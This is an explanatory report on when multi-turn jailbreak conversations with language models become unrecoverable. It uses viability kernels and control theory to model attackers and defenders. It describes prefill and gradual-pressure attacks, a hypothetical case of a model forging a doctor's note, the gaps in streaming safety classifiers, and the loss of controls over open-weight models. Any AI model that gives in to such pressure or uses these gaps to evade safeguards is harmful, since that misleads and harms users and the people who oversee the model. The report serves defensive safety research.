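# Points of no return in language model conversations under adversarial pressure

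## How a conversation can be pushed towards harmful output

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that write by predicting how a text will continue. Developers train these models to refuse requests for harmful material, but a user who keeps pressing over many messages can sometimes get a model to write what it refused at the start. A point of no return in such a conversation would be a step after which nobody could prevent the harmful output. It is an open question whether conversations have such steps and how an observer could tell that one had passed.

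Suppose an employee asks a chatbot for a forged doctor's note to cover a day off, and the model declines. The employee's next four messages dispute the refusal and ask about related things, some of which the model answers. In reply to the sixth message, the model writes the note, inventing a doctor for it. Someone could arguably have stopped this as late as turn six, because no note existed until then. But by turn three the conversation may already have been heading towards a note unless someone intervened, and by turn five the usual interventions might have failed. Determining when the outcome could still have been prevented requires knowing what changes in the system between one turn and the next.

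### What changes between turns

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. If $c$ is the text before the answer and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the answer, the model produces exactly that answer with probability

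$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i \mid c,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. An answer that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with a clinic's letterhead will probably continue as a letter. Because the model samples each token at random from these probabilities, the same conversation can end in a refusal on one run and a forged note on the next. So whether someone could have prevented the forged note is a question of probability.

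These probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay fixed during a conversation. The context is the text in front of the model at that moment. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users by Claude's developer, Anthropic, likewise says that whatever Claude knows comes from either training or the current context. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once, including its own answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a maximum of up to a million tokens for several Claude models.

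The model keeps nothing between turns. *Create a Message*, Anthropic's reference page for developers who call Claude from their own programs, calls such conversations "stateless". With each new message, the program resends all the earlier ones, including the model's own answers. Unless the operator has changed the model or its settings, the model that writes the note at turn six is therefore the same function that refused at turn one, and the drift comes entirely from the context.

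That context also includes instructions that operators put before the user's first message and, in some products, notes that the model wrote in earlier conversations. When the context window fills up, the software may have the model summarise the conversation and replace the original turns with the summary. Anthropic warns that details can get lost this way, and these could presumably include a refusal from the first turn.

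Here, the state of a conversation means everything that determines the probabilities of what the model writes next. For most purposes, the text so far is enough to specify it. Anyone who has the weights and the full text can therefore restore the state after turn three and continue the conversation from there a hundred times, with or without an intervention. This makes conversations with a model easier to study than conversations between people, which can't be restored and rerun.

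The model also receives the whole exchange as one unbroken string. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, stresses in *Chat templates* that a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens". A chat template is the rule that turns a list of messages into this sequence. It wraps each message in reserved tokens that mark whether the user, the assistant or the operator wrote it, and it usually ends with an assistant header, the marker that opens the model's turn. Without that header, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the markers as structural delimiters that the model learns to parse; they have no meaning of their own. The model therefore learns to distinguish the user's text from its own during training, as it learns everything else it does with text.

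### Refusal training and the ways round it

A model that has only learned to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers add one through further training, usually in two stages. For example, in *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) built a defence on a small Llama model from Meta. In the first stage, they collected hostile and harmless conversations and had a stronger model label the right response at each turn. Wherever the label was "decline", they replaced the original answer with a safe refusal. They then adjusted the weights to make the resulting answers more probable. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each conversation, a scoring procedure rated them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more probable.

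The scoring has to penalize needless refusals as well as harmful answers. A model that learns only from refusals will start refusing people who ask how to kill a process on their computer, a fault known as over-refusal. Miah and colleagues therefore included conversations on sensitive but harmless subjects, and they penalized a flat refusal as much as a harmful answer when the right response was to help.

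Refusal training only changes the probabilities of a model's outputs. It makes refusals likely in contexts that resemble the training examples, but how far this carries over to other contexts has to be tested. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) notes that most safety training uses short examples with a single prompt, which the sixth turn of an argument about a doctor's note does not much resemble. Operators can also add classifiers that block some messages or answers, but these are part of the system around the model.

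A multi-turn jailbreak is a series of user messages that gets a model to produce output it would refuse to give if asked directly. The attacker pursues the aim over several messages, most of them harmless on their own, and can adapt each one to the model's last answer. Some attackers escalate gradually, some split the task into parts, and some keep asking.

Another method uses a prefill, which is text that someone else places at the start of the model's answer and that the model then continues. Developers use prefills for ordinary purposes. In Anthropic's example, the user asks a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, and the developer begins the answer with "The best answer is (", so the model has to write little more than the letter. An attacker can instead use a prefill to begin an answer that complies with a harmful request. The prefill depth is the number of tokens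 already in place when the model takes over. By varying it, experimenters can test how far into a harmful answer a model will still stop complying.

Providers can block prefilled answers on their own servers. Anthropic's *Errors* lists five Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, for which requests with a prefilled answer fail. Developers can also alter the earlier turns, since their own program sends them. For some accounts, Anthropic now returns an error if someone has altered the messages before an earlier block of the model's reasoning. Neither measure can protect a model whose weights are public, because whoever runs it controls the entire token sequence.

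### Counting successes

Researchers have to decide which answers count as harmful before they can say that an attack worked. Tests produce thousands of answers, so they mostly leave the decision to a judge, typically another language model with a scoring guide. A common guide runs from 1 to 5. In *Snare* (2026), a paper on defences, a 3 means that the model engaged with the request and partly complied, a 4 that it partly answered and included plainly prohibited content, and a 5 that it did everything the user asked. Only a 5 counts as a jailbreak. One experiment in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) also used a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5 but counted every score above 1, partly because the judge's scores varied at random.

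The choice of rule matters a good deal for locating a point of no return. Suppose that at turn four the model had drafted the doctor's note but left the doctor's name blank. A judge might well score that a 3 or a 4. The conversation would then have failed at turn four under the lenient rule and at turn six under the strict one. Any turn proposed as the last chance to prevent the failure shifts accordingly.

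The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that figures from different studies often cannot be compared. One reason is that studies allow different numbers of tries. If a request succeeds with probability $p$ on a single try, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. If the model refuses 99 times in 100, so that $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 98% over 392 tries, the number used in one well-known study. Other studies divide successes by attempts instead of requests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) does so, and counts a jailbreak only when at least four of five judges agree.

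Judges also make mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate of success, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The rate that a study can expect to report is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. One system appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%, because the judge's balance of false positives and false negatives differs between them.

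*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that researchers testing multi-turn attacks report the maximum number of turns, whether the conversation starts over between trials, and whether success means one harmful answer or a completed harmful task.

With those cautions, multi-turn pressure still works on some current models. Salmani and Lewis tested three models with public weights, from OpenAI, Meta and Google, on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing the request, with no special jailbreak method, and a safety classifier labelled every answer safe or unsafe. Depending on the model and the request, 85–100% of first answers were safe, falling to 38–61% by the sixth answer and 15–44% by the fifty-first.

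These figures show the share of safe answers at a given depth, which is more informative than a count of conversations that failed at some point. A model with a constant 10% chance of slipping at every answer would slip at least once in 47% of six-answer conversations, yet its share of safe answers would stay at 90% throughout. Here the share itself fell, so the later contexts did make unsafe answers more likely. Salmani and Lewis did not separate the effect of length from that of the repeated requests or of the model's own earlier concessions. The models were also fairly small, and the results come from only two requests and one automated judge. An average over many conversations also cannot show whether any single conversation could still have returned to safe answers.

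### Three things people call a point of no return

People use the phrase for at least three different things, and the doctor's note can illustrate them all.

A "point of no return" sometimes means the point after which the model will fail unless someone intervenes. Suppose an employee is pressing a model to forge a note, and after turn three nearly every continuation ends in a forgery if the employee keeps going and nobody steps in. An observer can check this by restoring the conversation to that turn and running it many times. Even then, a single reminder of the rules might be enough to prevent the forgery.

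A much stronger claim is that the model will fail whatever the defender does. This means little until the defender's permitted actions are specified. Suppose the defender can only insert a reminder, and reminders almost always work after turn three but almost never after turn five. The conversation then passed its point of no return for reminders somewhere between those turns. If the defender can also end the conversation before an answer reaches the user, there may be no such point. In control theory, the viability kernel is the set of states from which some sequence of permitted actions avoids failure forever. The stronger claim is that the conversation has left this set.

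A conversation can also pass a point of no return when the user already has what they need to cause harm. Once the employee has saved the forged note, the employer will still receive it, even if the model apologises at turn seven and refuses everything from then on. In this case the model may have recovered completely. The point of no return can come before the answer that a judge would flag, if earlier answers together gave the employee enough to write the note without further help. The last of those earlier answers is the harm-enabling turn.

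The rest of this report treats the three separately and uses "point of no return" on its own in the stronger "whatever is done" sense, always relative to a stated list of interventions. Because the model samples its tokens at random, a claim of "will fail" must also include a probability and a time span, such as at least 95% within the next ten turns.

Once a harmful output has reached the user, nobody can prevent it, and an output that nobody can prevent will also occur if nobody intervenes. But an output that will occur without intervention may still be preventable, and one that can no longer be prevented may not have reached the user yet. Much of the confusion comes from treating these conditions as equivalent. An attack success rate normally describes conversations in which nobody intervened beyond the defences already running. Even a rate of 100% would therefore show only that the system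 fails against that attacker without further intervention.

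## The mathematics of states from which failure cannot be avoided

Control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time, defines exactly when a system will fail no matter what anyone does. The definition comes from viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin developed to find the starting states from which a system can stay within given limits. Engineers have applied the theory to vehicles and robots, but its definitions require only a set of states and a rule for moving between them, and a conversation with a language model has both.

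### States that have not failed but will

Let $X$ be the set of all states, and let time run in steps, where one step is a user's message together with the model's reply. At each step $t$ the defender chooses an action $u_t$ from those available, and a rule $f$ gives the next state:

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$$

The failure set $\mathcal F$ contains the states that count as harm, and $K$ contains all the others. Each sequence of actions produces a sequence of states, which Aubin calls an evolution. Leaving out chance and the attacker for the moment, the viability kernel is

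$$\mathrm{Viab}(K)=\{x_0\in K:\ \text{some actions } u_0,u_1,\dots \text{ give } x_t\in K \text{ for every } t\ge 0\}$$

In *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, Aubin (1999) defines the kernel in the same way for differential equations, where time is continuous. He shows that it is the largest part of $K$ in which the system can stay forever, so a defender who starts in the kernel always has an action that keeps the system there. Aubin calls the rest of $K$ a repeller, a set that every evolution leaves in finite time. These evolutions can only leave into failure, because any state from which the system could reach the kernel would already belong to the kernel.

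*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a toy spaceship that hovers above the ground. The ship can be in states 1 to 5, and state 5 is a crash. Gravity is stronger near the ground, and at each step the ship can fire its thrusters at one of two strengths or leave them off. The kernel is $\{1,2,3\}$. In state 4 the ship has not crashed, but no thruster setting will keep it from reaching state 5. In state 3, only one of the three actions avoids a crash. The paper uses the number of actions that avoid a crash as a measure of safety, since some states in the kernel leave much more room for error than others.

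States from which failure is unavoidable can outnumber the safe ones. In *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, Liniger and Lygeros (2017) studied miniature cars on a track 37 cm wide, where failure means leaving the track. They computed the viability kernel, the set of states from which the car can stay on the track. It contained about 35% of the on-track states in their grid. In the other 65%, the car was still on the track, but its position, heading and speed already made leaving unavoidable in their simplified model. A planner that checks only whether its next few moves stay on the track can drive into such a state without detecting it.

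Roboticists call the same thing an inevitable collision state. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the car is 20 metres from a wall and has no room to steer round it, the car will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately.

### Finding the kernel by removing states

With a small number of states, anyone can find the kernel by striking states out. Liniger and Lygeros give the rule:

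$$K^0=K,\qquad K^{n+1}=\{x\in K^n:\ f(x,u)\in K^n \text{ for some } u\}$$

An algorithm for finding the kernel starts with the set of all states that have not failed. It removes each state from which all actions lead outside the set, and repeats this because each removal may leave other states with no action that stays in the set. When a round removes nothing, the remaining states are the kernel.

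Suppose a conversation has five states. A is an ordinary exchange, B and C are closer to harm, D is the last state before harm, and H is harm itself. At each step, the defender decides whether the model refuses or continues. Once the conversation reaches H, it stays there.

| State | If the model refuses | If the model continues |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | B |
| B | A | C |
| C | B if the attacker idles, D if the attacker pushes | D |
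| D | H | H |

Suppose first that the attacker always idles. The procedure starts with A, B, C and D. The first round removes D, because both of its moves lead to H. The second round removes nothing, because A can stay at A, B can go to A and C can go to B, so the kernel is A, B and C.

The result is tidy because the example is so simple. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, 2011) uses the kernel algorithm to compute Julia sets, which are fractals produced by applying a short formula repeatedly. A very simple rule can therefore produce a kernel with an infinitely detailed boundary, so there may be no smooth boundary around the recoverable conversations.

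### Adding an attacker

An attacker who also moves turns the problem into a game. Write $v_t$ for the attacker's move, so that $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t,v_t)$. The discriminating kernel is the largest subset $D$ of $K$ with this property:

$$\text{for every } x\in D \text{ and every } v \text{ there is a } u \text{ such that } f(x,u,v)\in D$$

*Repeated games and qualitative differential games* credits Aubin with first defining the property. For this property, the removal rule now keeps a state after a round only if the defender has a good reply to every attacker move.

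In the five-state conversation, the first round again removes only D. The second round also removes C, because an attacker who pushes there sends the conversation to D whether the model refuses or continues. A and B remain because refusing in either state leads to A, so the kernel against a worst-case attacker is A and B. The text in C is the same as before, so whether the conversation can recover from C depends on the user as well as the text.

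If a single defence works against every attack, then every attack has a defence, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose an attacker can word a request in two ways, and the defender has two filters, each of which blocks a different wording, but can run only one at a time. The defender can block either wording by reading the message before choosing a filter, but cannot guarantee a block when choosing beforehand, because neither filter works against both wordings.

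Liniger and Lygeros point out that the discriminating kernel assumes the defender can see the opponent's current move. Without that knowledge, the right set is the leadership kernel, which is the same size or smaller. The assumption fits a safeguard that reads each message before acting, but not an instruction that the operator fixed before the conversation. In the five-state example, the two kernels are the same because nothing works against a push at C, whichever side moves first.

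Hindsight gives the defender an even larger advantage. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) defines the discriminating kernel as the set of states where, for every disturbance over the whole period, some control over the same period keeps the system in $K$. Taken literally, this definition lets the defender choose after seeing the entire attack. A researcher who replays a recorded jailbreak and finds a reminder that would have prevented it has shown only this weak kind of avoidability, because in a live conversation the defender has to act before the next message arrives.

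Wetzlinger and Althoff list several definitions in the literature that use the same names for different orders of quantifiers. They name their own sets by the quantifiers to avoid this confusion. Anyone applying a "safe set" from control theory to conversations needs to check which order its definition uses.

### What the attacker can reach

The kernel describes how to stay out of trouble. Two related sets describe how a system arrives somewhere. Aubin and Lesne, in *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes*, define both for a target $C$ inside a permitted set $K$:

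$$\mathrm{Capt}(K,C)=\{x_0\in K:\ \text{at least one evolution reaches } C \text{ in finite time without leaving } K \text{ first}\}$$

$$\mathrm{Abs}(K,C)=\{x_0\in K:\ \text{every evolution reaches } C \text{ in finite time without leaving } K \text{ first}\}$$

$\mathrm{Capt}$ is the capture basin and $\mathrm{Abs}$ is the absorption basin, which always lies inside the capture basin. Aubin's terms vary a little. In his 1999 notes, he uses "capture basin" when there is no condition on the route and "viable-capture basin" when the system must stay in $K$ on the way. Here, "capture basin" always includes that condition.

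Now make harm the target and allow the system to pass through any state. With the defender as the only mover, a state lies outside the viability kernel when no evolution stays in $K$ for ever. That is the same as saying that every evolution reaches $\mathcal F$, so

$$X\setminus \mathrm{Viab}(K)=\mathrm{Abs}(X,\mathcal F)$$

With an attacker and finitely many states, the states outside the discriminating kernel are those from which the attacker has a strategy that ends in $\mathcal F$ whatever the defender replies. These states form an absorption basin for the defender, who cannot avoid $\mathcal F$, and a capture basin for the attacker, who has at least one way to reach it. In the five-state conversation with a worst-case attacker, they are C, D and H.

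For failure to be unavoidable, the attacker's route has to work against every reply. If it only had to work against some reply, the capture basin of H would contain all five states, because a model that always continues goes from A to H in four steps. *Victory and Defeat in Differential Games* (Aubin, 1988) distinguishes the possibility of winning from the certainty of winning or losing, and jailbreak experiments mostly establish the possibility. A successful attack proves that harm was reachable from the opening state given the model's actual replies, so the opening state is in the larger capture basin, which may well contain every conversation anyone could start.

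### Surviving without getting back

Suppose the defender can also stop the conversation. Stopping leads from any state except H to a new state S, which leads only to itself. The removal procedure now starts with A, B, C, D and S. Each has a move to S, so the first round removes nothing, and the kernel contains every state except H. D was previously lost against both kinds of attacker, and it is now recoverable only because stopping was added to the list of interventions.

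S also shows that a conversation can be safe without being back to normal. No move leads from S to A. The states from which the defender can get back to A, against the attacker in question and without passing through H, form a set of their own, and it can be much smaller than the kernel:

| Attacker and actions | States from which the defender can avoid harm for ever | States from which the defender can return to A |
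|---|---|---|
| Idle attacker, refuse or continue | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Worst-case attacker, refuse or continue | A, B | A, B |
| Worst-case attacker, refuse, continue or stop | A, B, C, D, S | A, B |

State 3 of the toy spaceship is also such a state. From there the ship can keep from crashing indefinitely, but it can never get back to state 1 or 2. Heim and colleagues explain that researchers often use kernels interchangeably with back-reachable sets, the states from which a system can reach some safe target. The two are the same when every state in the kernel can reach every other. They differ when, for example, obstacles keep a walking robot from reaching its goal but do not make it fall.

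In a conversation, the equivalent would be a model that has started to refuse all requests, including harmless ones. This conversation would count as lost if recovery means a return to ordinary help, but as safe if recovery means the absence of harm.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) notes that when failure does not end the run, a system that has left the viability kernel, the set of states from which it can avoid failure, may return to it, but only after failing. So if a model produces something harmful and then goes back to refusing, the later refusals are not evidence that anyone could have prevented the harm.

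### A number for each state

The kernel only sorts states into safe and lost. A safety value function also records how close to failure the system has to come. It starts from a margin $\ell(x)$, a number that is positive for states in $K$ and negative for states in $\mathcal F$. The value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin along the whole future of the conversation, when the defender plays as well as possible and the attacker does their worst. It satisfies a Bellman recursion, which is an equation that expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

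$$V(x)=\min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \min_{v}\max_{u} V\big(f(x,u,v)\big)\Big\}$$

In the inner part, the attacker makes the move that is worst for the defender, and the defender then makes its best reply. The outer minimum keeps the current margin if no later margin is smaller. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. If the defender must act without seeing the attacker's move, $\max_u\min_v$ replaces $\min_v\max_u$.

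To compute $V$, set it equal to the margins and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until nothing changes. With margins chosen for illustration and a worst-case attacker, the five-state conversation settles after two rounds:

| | A | B | C | D | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin $\ell$ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| After one round | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| After two rounds | 4 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

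The negative values spread backwards from H just as the removals did. Changing the margins can change the size of the values but not their signs. For example, giving A a margin of 40 instead of 4 would not make the conversation safer.

The starting point also matters, because the recursion has more than one solution. A function that assigns −1 to every state satisfies it but wrongly classifies A and B as lost. Starting from the margins leads to the correct solution, which is the largest. A value function estimated from data could therefore fit the equation perfectly and still be wrong.

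In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. Wetzlinger and Althoff describe the standard method, which solves this equation on a grid and finds the states where the solution is zero or less. *Dynamic Decision Modeling for Viable Short and Long Term Production Policies* (2025) uses a related equation to find a capture basin in production planning.

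But the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. Liniger and Lygeros needed 65 million grid points for a car model with four variables. A conversation would need far more, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ possible texts of only 100 tokens. Wetzlinger and Althoff can handle more than a hundred variables without a grid, but only for linear systems, and a language model is nonlinear. Training a neural network to output the value function scales better, but as they note, it invalidates all safety guarantees.

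Reinforcement learning uses "value function" differently, to mean the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A low sum does not necessarily mean that failure is unavoidable. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) connects the two ideas for systems without randomness. It proves that the best policy avoids failure wherever it can once the penalty for failing exceeds some finite threshold, though often nobody can compute that threshold.

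Discounting can also hide a lost state. If each step multiplies the weight of later outcomes by 0.9, an unavoidable failure 50 steps away counts about 0.5% as much as an immediate one. A small expected penalty may therefore mean that failure is unlikely, or that it is certain but distant.

### Deadlines

Experiments on conversations last for a limited number of turns, so they cannot show whether a model stays safe forever. Over a finite horizon, the corresponding object is the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the system enters $\mathcal F$ within $T$ steps. The controlled tube contains the states from which the attacker can force this whatever the defender does, and the uncontrolled tube contains those from which it happens when nobody intervenes and the model behaves as usual.

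Suppose that the model in the five-state conversation always continues when left alone, and that the attacker is a worst-case one. The tubes then grow like this:

| Steps allowed | Uncontrolled tube | Controlled tube (refuse or continue) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, H | D, H |
| 2 | C, D, H | C, D, H |
| 3 | B, C, D, H | C, D, H |
| 4 | A, B, C, D, H | C, D, H |

The controlled tube for a given number of steps consists of H and the states removed after that many rounds of the removal procedure. It stops growing at two steps, while the uncontrolled tube keeps growing until it contains every state. A and B are the states where harm is approaching but the defender can still prevent it. An attack success rate normally reflects only the uncontrolled tube, which here includes A.

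A short deadline can also make states look safer than they are. Aubin's 1999 notes define a $T$-viability kernel as the set of states from which the system can stay in the permitted set for a time $T$. As $T$ increases, the kernel either shrinks or stays the same. Against the worst attacker, C looks recoverable over one step but not over two.

Wetzlinger and Althoff also distinguish between reaching the target at a given moment and reaching it at some point during an interval. Suppose a defender can delay a harmful answer from turn nine to turn ten but cannot prevent it, and the state counts as harmful only during the turn when the answer is given. The attacker can then guarantee harm by turn ten, but cannot guarantee which of the two turns will be harmful. Testing each turn separately would therefore miss that harm is unavoidable. This problem disappears if harm is permanent, because a conversation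 that fails at turn nine still counts as failed at turn ten.

### When the same action can have different results

The definitions so far assume that an action always has the same result, but a language model samples its answers at random. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues allow the defender's actions to be random and define the kernel as the states from which some policy avoids failure with probability 1. That standard is too strict for most language models. If every step has at least a 0.1% risk of harm whatever the defender does, the probability of avoiding harm indefinitely is zero, and the kernel is empty.

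A probabilistic kernel relaxes the standard by fixing a horizon $T$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{Viab}_{T,\varepsilon}(K)=\{x_0\in K:\ \text{some policy ensures } \Pr(x_1,\dots,x_T\in K)\ge 1-\varepsilon\ \text{against every attacker}\}$$

A policy here is a rule for choosing actions as the conversation unfolds. With a constant risk of 0.1% per step and a tolerance of 5%, a state belongs to this kernel for horizons of up to 51 steps but not for 52 or more, even though the model and the text are the same.

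The probability covers the whole horizon, which is a stricter requirement than a low risk at each step. Massiani and colleagues call a policy $\delta$-safe if it assigns a probability of at most $\delta$ to each action that leaves the kernel. If $\delta$ is 1% and one such action is available at every step, the chance of staying in the kernel for 100 steps could be as low as 37%.

A recursion gives the best probability that the defender can secure. Let $p_n(x)$ be the probability of avoiding harm for $n$ more steps, with $p_0=1$ on $K$ and $p_n=0$ on $\mathcal F$ for every $n$. For $x$ in $K$,

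$$p_{n+1}(x)=\min_v\max_u\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,u,v)\,p_n(x')$$

where $P(x'\mid x,u,v)$ is the probability that the next state is $x'$. The kernel contains the states where $p_T(x)\ge 1-\varepsilon$.

A variant of the five-state conversation changes one move and still has no stop action. When the attacker pushes at C and the model refuses, the conversation returns to B with probability 80% and goes to D with probability 20%. Over any horizon of two or more steps, the best achievable probability of avoiding harm is 100% from A and B, 80% from C and zero from D. Because C carries at least a 20% risk of harm, it is in the kernel if the tolerance is 25% and outside it if the tolerance is 5%.

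By the 5% standard, a conversation that enters C has passed its point of no return, even though a defender who refuses at once will still prevent the harm four times out of five. Being outside the kernel at 95% is a much weaker condition than being 95% certain to fail, and only D meets both conditions.

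## Why the answer depends on which interventions are allowed

A short argument seems to show that some conversations with a language model are beyond saving:

1. What the model writes next depends only on its weights and its context.
2. Some contexts make a harmful continuation nearly certain.
3. Later text cannot erase earlier text.
4. Therefore, a conversation that reaches such a context is lost.

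The claim about weights and context is correct, except that it leaves out the sampling settings. But defenders can use the context as much as attackers can. If a harmful answer depends on the context, changing the context may prevent it.

The claim about near-certainty is plausible too, but it is weaker than the argument needs. Let $h(c)$ be the probability of a harmful answer after context $c$. Near-certainty means that $h(c)$ is close to 1. Adding a reminder $r$ gives a new context, $c+r$, with its own probability. The conversation is lost only if $h(c+r)$ stays close to 1 for every $r$ the defender could add, and the premises don't establish that.

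Whether earlier text can be removed depends on who is acting. A user typing into a chat window can usually only add to the conversation. An operator's program can leave out any part of the conversation it resends to the model, or start a new one. Text can also drop out without anyone choosing to remove it. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) considers a model whose context holds $C$ tokens and loses the oldest as new ones arrive. The opening prompt is gone after $C+1$ steps, which helps the defender if the attacker wrote that prompt.

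Whether a conversation is lost depends on which interventions the defender is allowed. If the defender can only add text, and no text of the permitted length lowers $h$ enough, then that defender can't save the conversation. A defender allowed other interventions might still be able to.

### From doing nothing to deleting the history

The table lists the main interventions, from weakest to strongest. In each row, the defender can also use all the interventions above it. The last column gives invented results for the forged doctor's note, which the model writes at turn six.

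| Intervention | Who can use it | What it changes | Point of no return in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Nothing | Turn 3 |
| Resampling | Whoever runs the model or can request another answer | The random draw | Turn 4 |
| Later message or inserted text | Users can send messages; operators and providers can also insert text elsewhere | The context, by adding to it | Turn 5 |
| Activation steering | Whoever can change the model's internal numbers | The computation behind each token | Partway through the answer at turn 6 |
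| Halting by an output classifier | Whoever controls what reaches the user | Whether the answer arrives | None before the note gets out, if the classifier fires in time |
| Deleting history | Operators and providers, and users in some products | The context, by removing text | None before the note gets out, if someone acts in time |

Allowing another intervention can't make a conversation harder to save, because the defender can ignore it. So as interventions are added, the point of no return can only stay where it is, move later or disappear. This holds only if the earlier interventions remain available, because steering by itself might fail where a reminder would have worked.

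Resampling means drawing several answers from the same context and keeping the safest. If each answer is harmful with probability $p$, all $n$ are harmful with probability $p^n$. To bring that probability below 5%, the defender needs 29 draws at $p=90\%$ and 299 at $p=99\%$. This assumes independent draws and a judge that always recognises a safe answer. If the software always picks the most probable token, every draw is identical and resampling doesn't help.

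A message or an insertion changes the context, so it can work even when every draw from the original context fails. Anyone in the conversation can send a message, but only whoever assembles the token sequence can insert text into the operator's instructions or the model's answer. A second assistant header in the middle of an answer also counts as inserted text.

Steering changes a model's internal activations while it writes. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) estimate a safety value from one layer's activations. When the value falls to a threshold, their method tries small random changes to those activations and keeps the one with the highest estimated value. They define the controlled backward tube, which accounts for interventions, but the value they compute in practice assumes that nobody intervenes. They describe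 harm as "inevitable" when this value is zero or less, yet their steering substantially reduces unsafe output, so "inevitable" means only that harm follows if nobody intervenes.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) make the dependence on the defender's options explicit in *From Refusal to Recovery*. Their safe set is in effect a viability kernel, the set of states from which the defender can still keep the system safe using the available actions. They train a fallback policy that replaces a risky action with a safer one, partly because refusing to act is not always safe for an agent.

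Deleting history can undo the drift. If the program drops everything after turn one, the model returns to the state it was in then. But the employee can start pressing again, and the model may drift the same way.

### If the defender can always stop

If the defender can stop the conversation, every state short of harm is recoverable, as in the five-state example. Most chatbot providers can stop an answer. One could object that this makes the question trivial, since a conversation would become unrecoverable only after the harm had happened.

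The objection is correct about a defender who can always stop and always knows when to. It also shows that no text makes a harmful outcome inevitable by itself. Real defenders are in a worse position, though, because they have to recognise the danger before the answer is finished.

Chatbots usually send an answer to the user while the model is still writing it. A classifier that waits for the whole answer has the most evidence, but the user may have read everything by then. A classifier that judges every token can act sooner, but it can't use the tokens still to come, as *FreoStream* (2026) notes, and it has many chances to be wrong. *Kelp* (2025) describes systems in which one false alarm halts the whole response. If a classifier in such a system wrongly flagged one harmless token in 10,000, independently each time, it would halt about 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token answers.

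*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) proposes waiting until the classifier has flagged $k$ tokens. With $k=2$, false alarms in this example fall to about 0.5% of answers. Real errors probably cluster, so the gain would be smaller. Waiting also lets more harmful text through.

A provider can hold back text while checking it. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that reads each sentence while the main model writes the next one, so the user sees only sentences that have passed. Across five benchmarks, the guard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. On one of these benchmarks, WildGuardTest, it caught 83.5% of unsafe answers within one sentence, 88.7% within two and 94.4% within six. GPT-5.5, used as a guard without special training, caught only 39.4% within two sentences on the same benchmark.

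The guard had not caught 5.6% of the unsafe answers after six sentences. Some of these may have become harmful only later. But suppose that a conversation is certain to produce a harmful answer, and that this guard is the only defence and misses 5.6% of such answers. The state then fails a 95% standard even though the provider can stop the model. The intervention is to stop the model if the guard fires, and an attacker can look for harmful answers on which it doesn't. Soatto and colleagues likewise warn that a filter with a blurred boundary cannot give guarantees and may act "too little too late".

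Some guards can act before the reply starts. *PGuard* (2026) uses the model's internal activations to classify the user's message at that point, and then to classify each token as the model writes it. It can pass flagged content to a slower guard for closer checking. This gives the defender more time, but it still relies on a classifier.

When the attacker runs the weights, the defender cannot stop the conversation, because whoever runs the model chooses the software around it and can remove the classifier. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) also note in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that people with access to the weights can retrain a safe model into an unsafe one. The developer can no longer resample, insert text or delete it. With no interventions left, the controlled and uncontrolled tubes are the same, and the answer depends only on how the model behaves without intervention.

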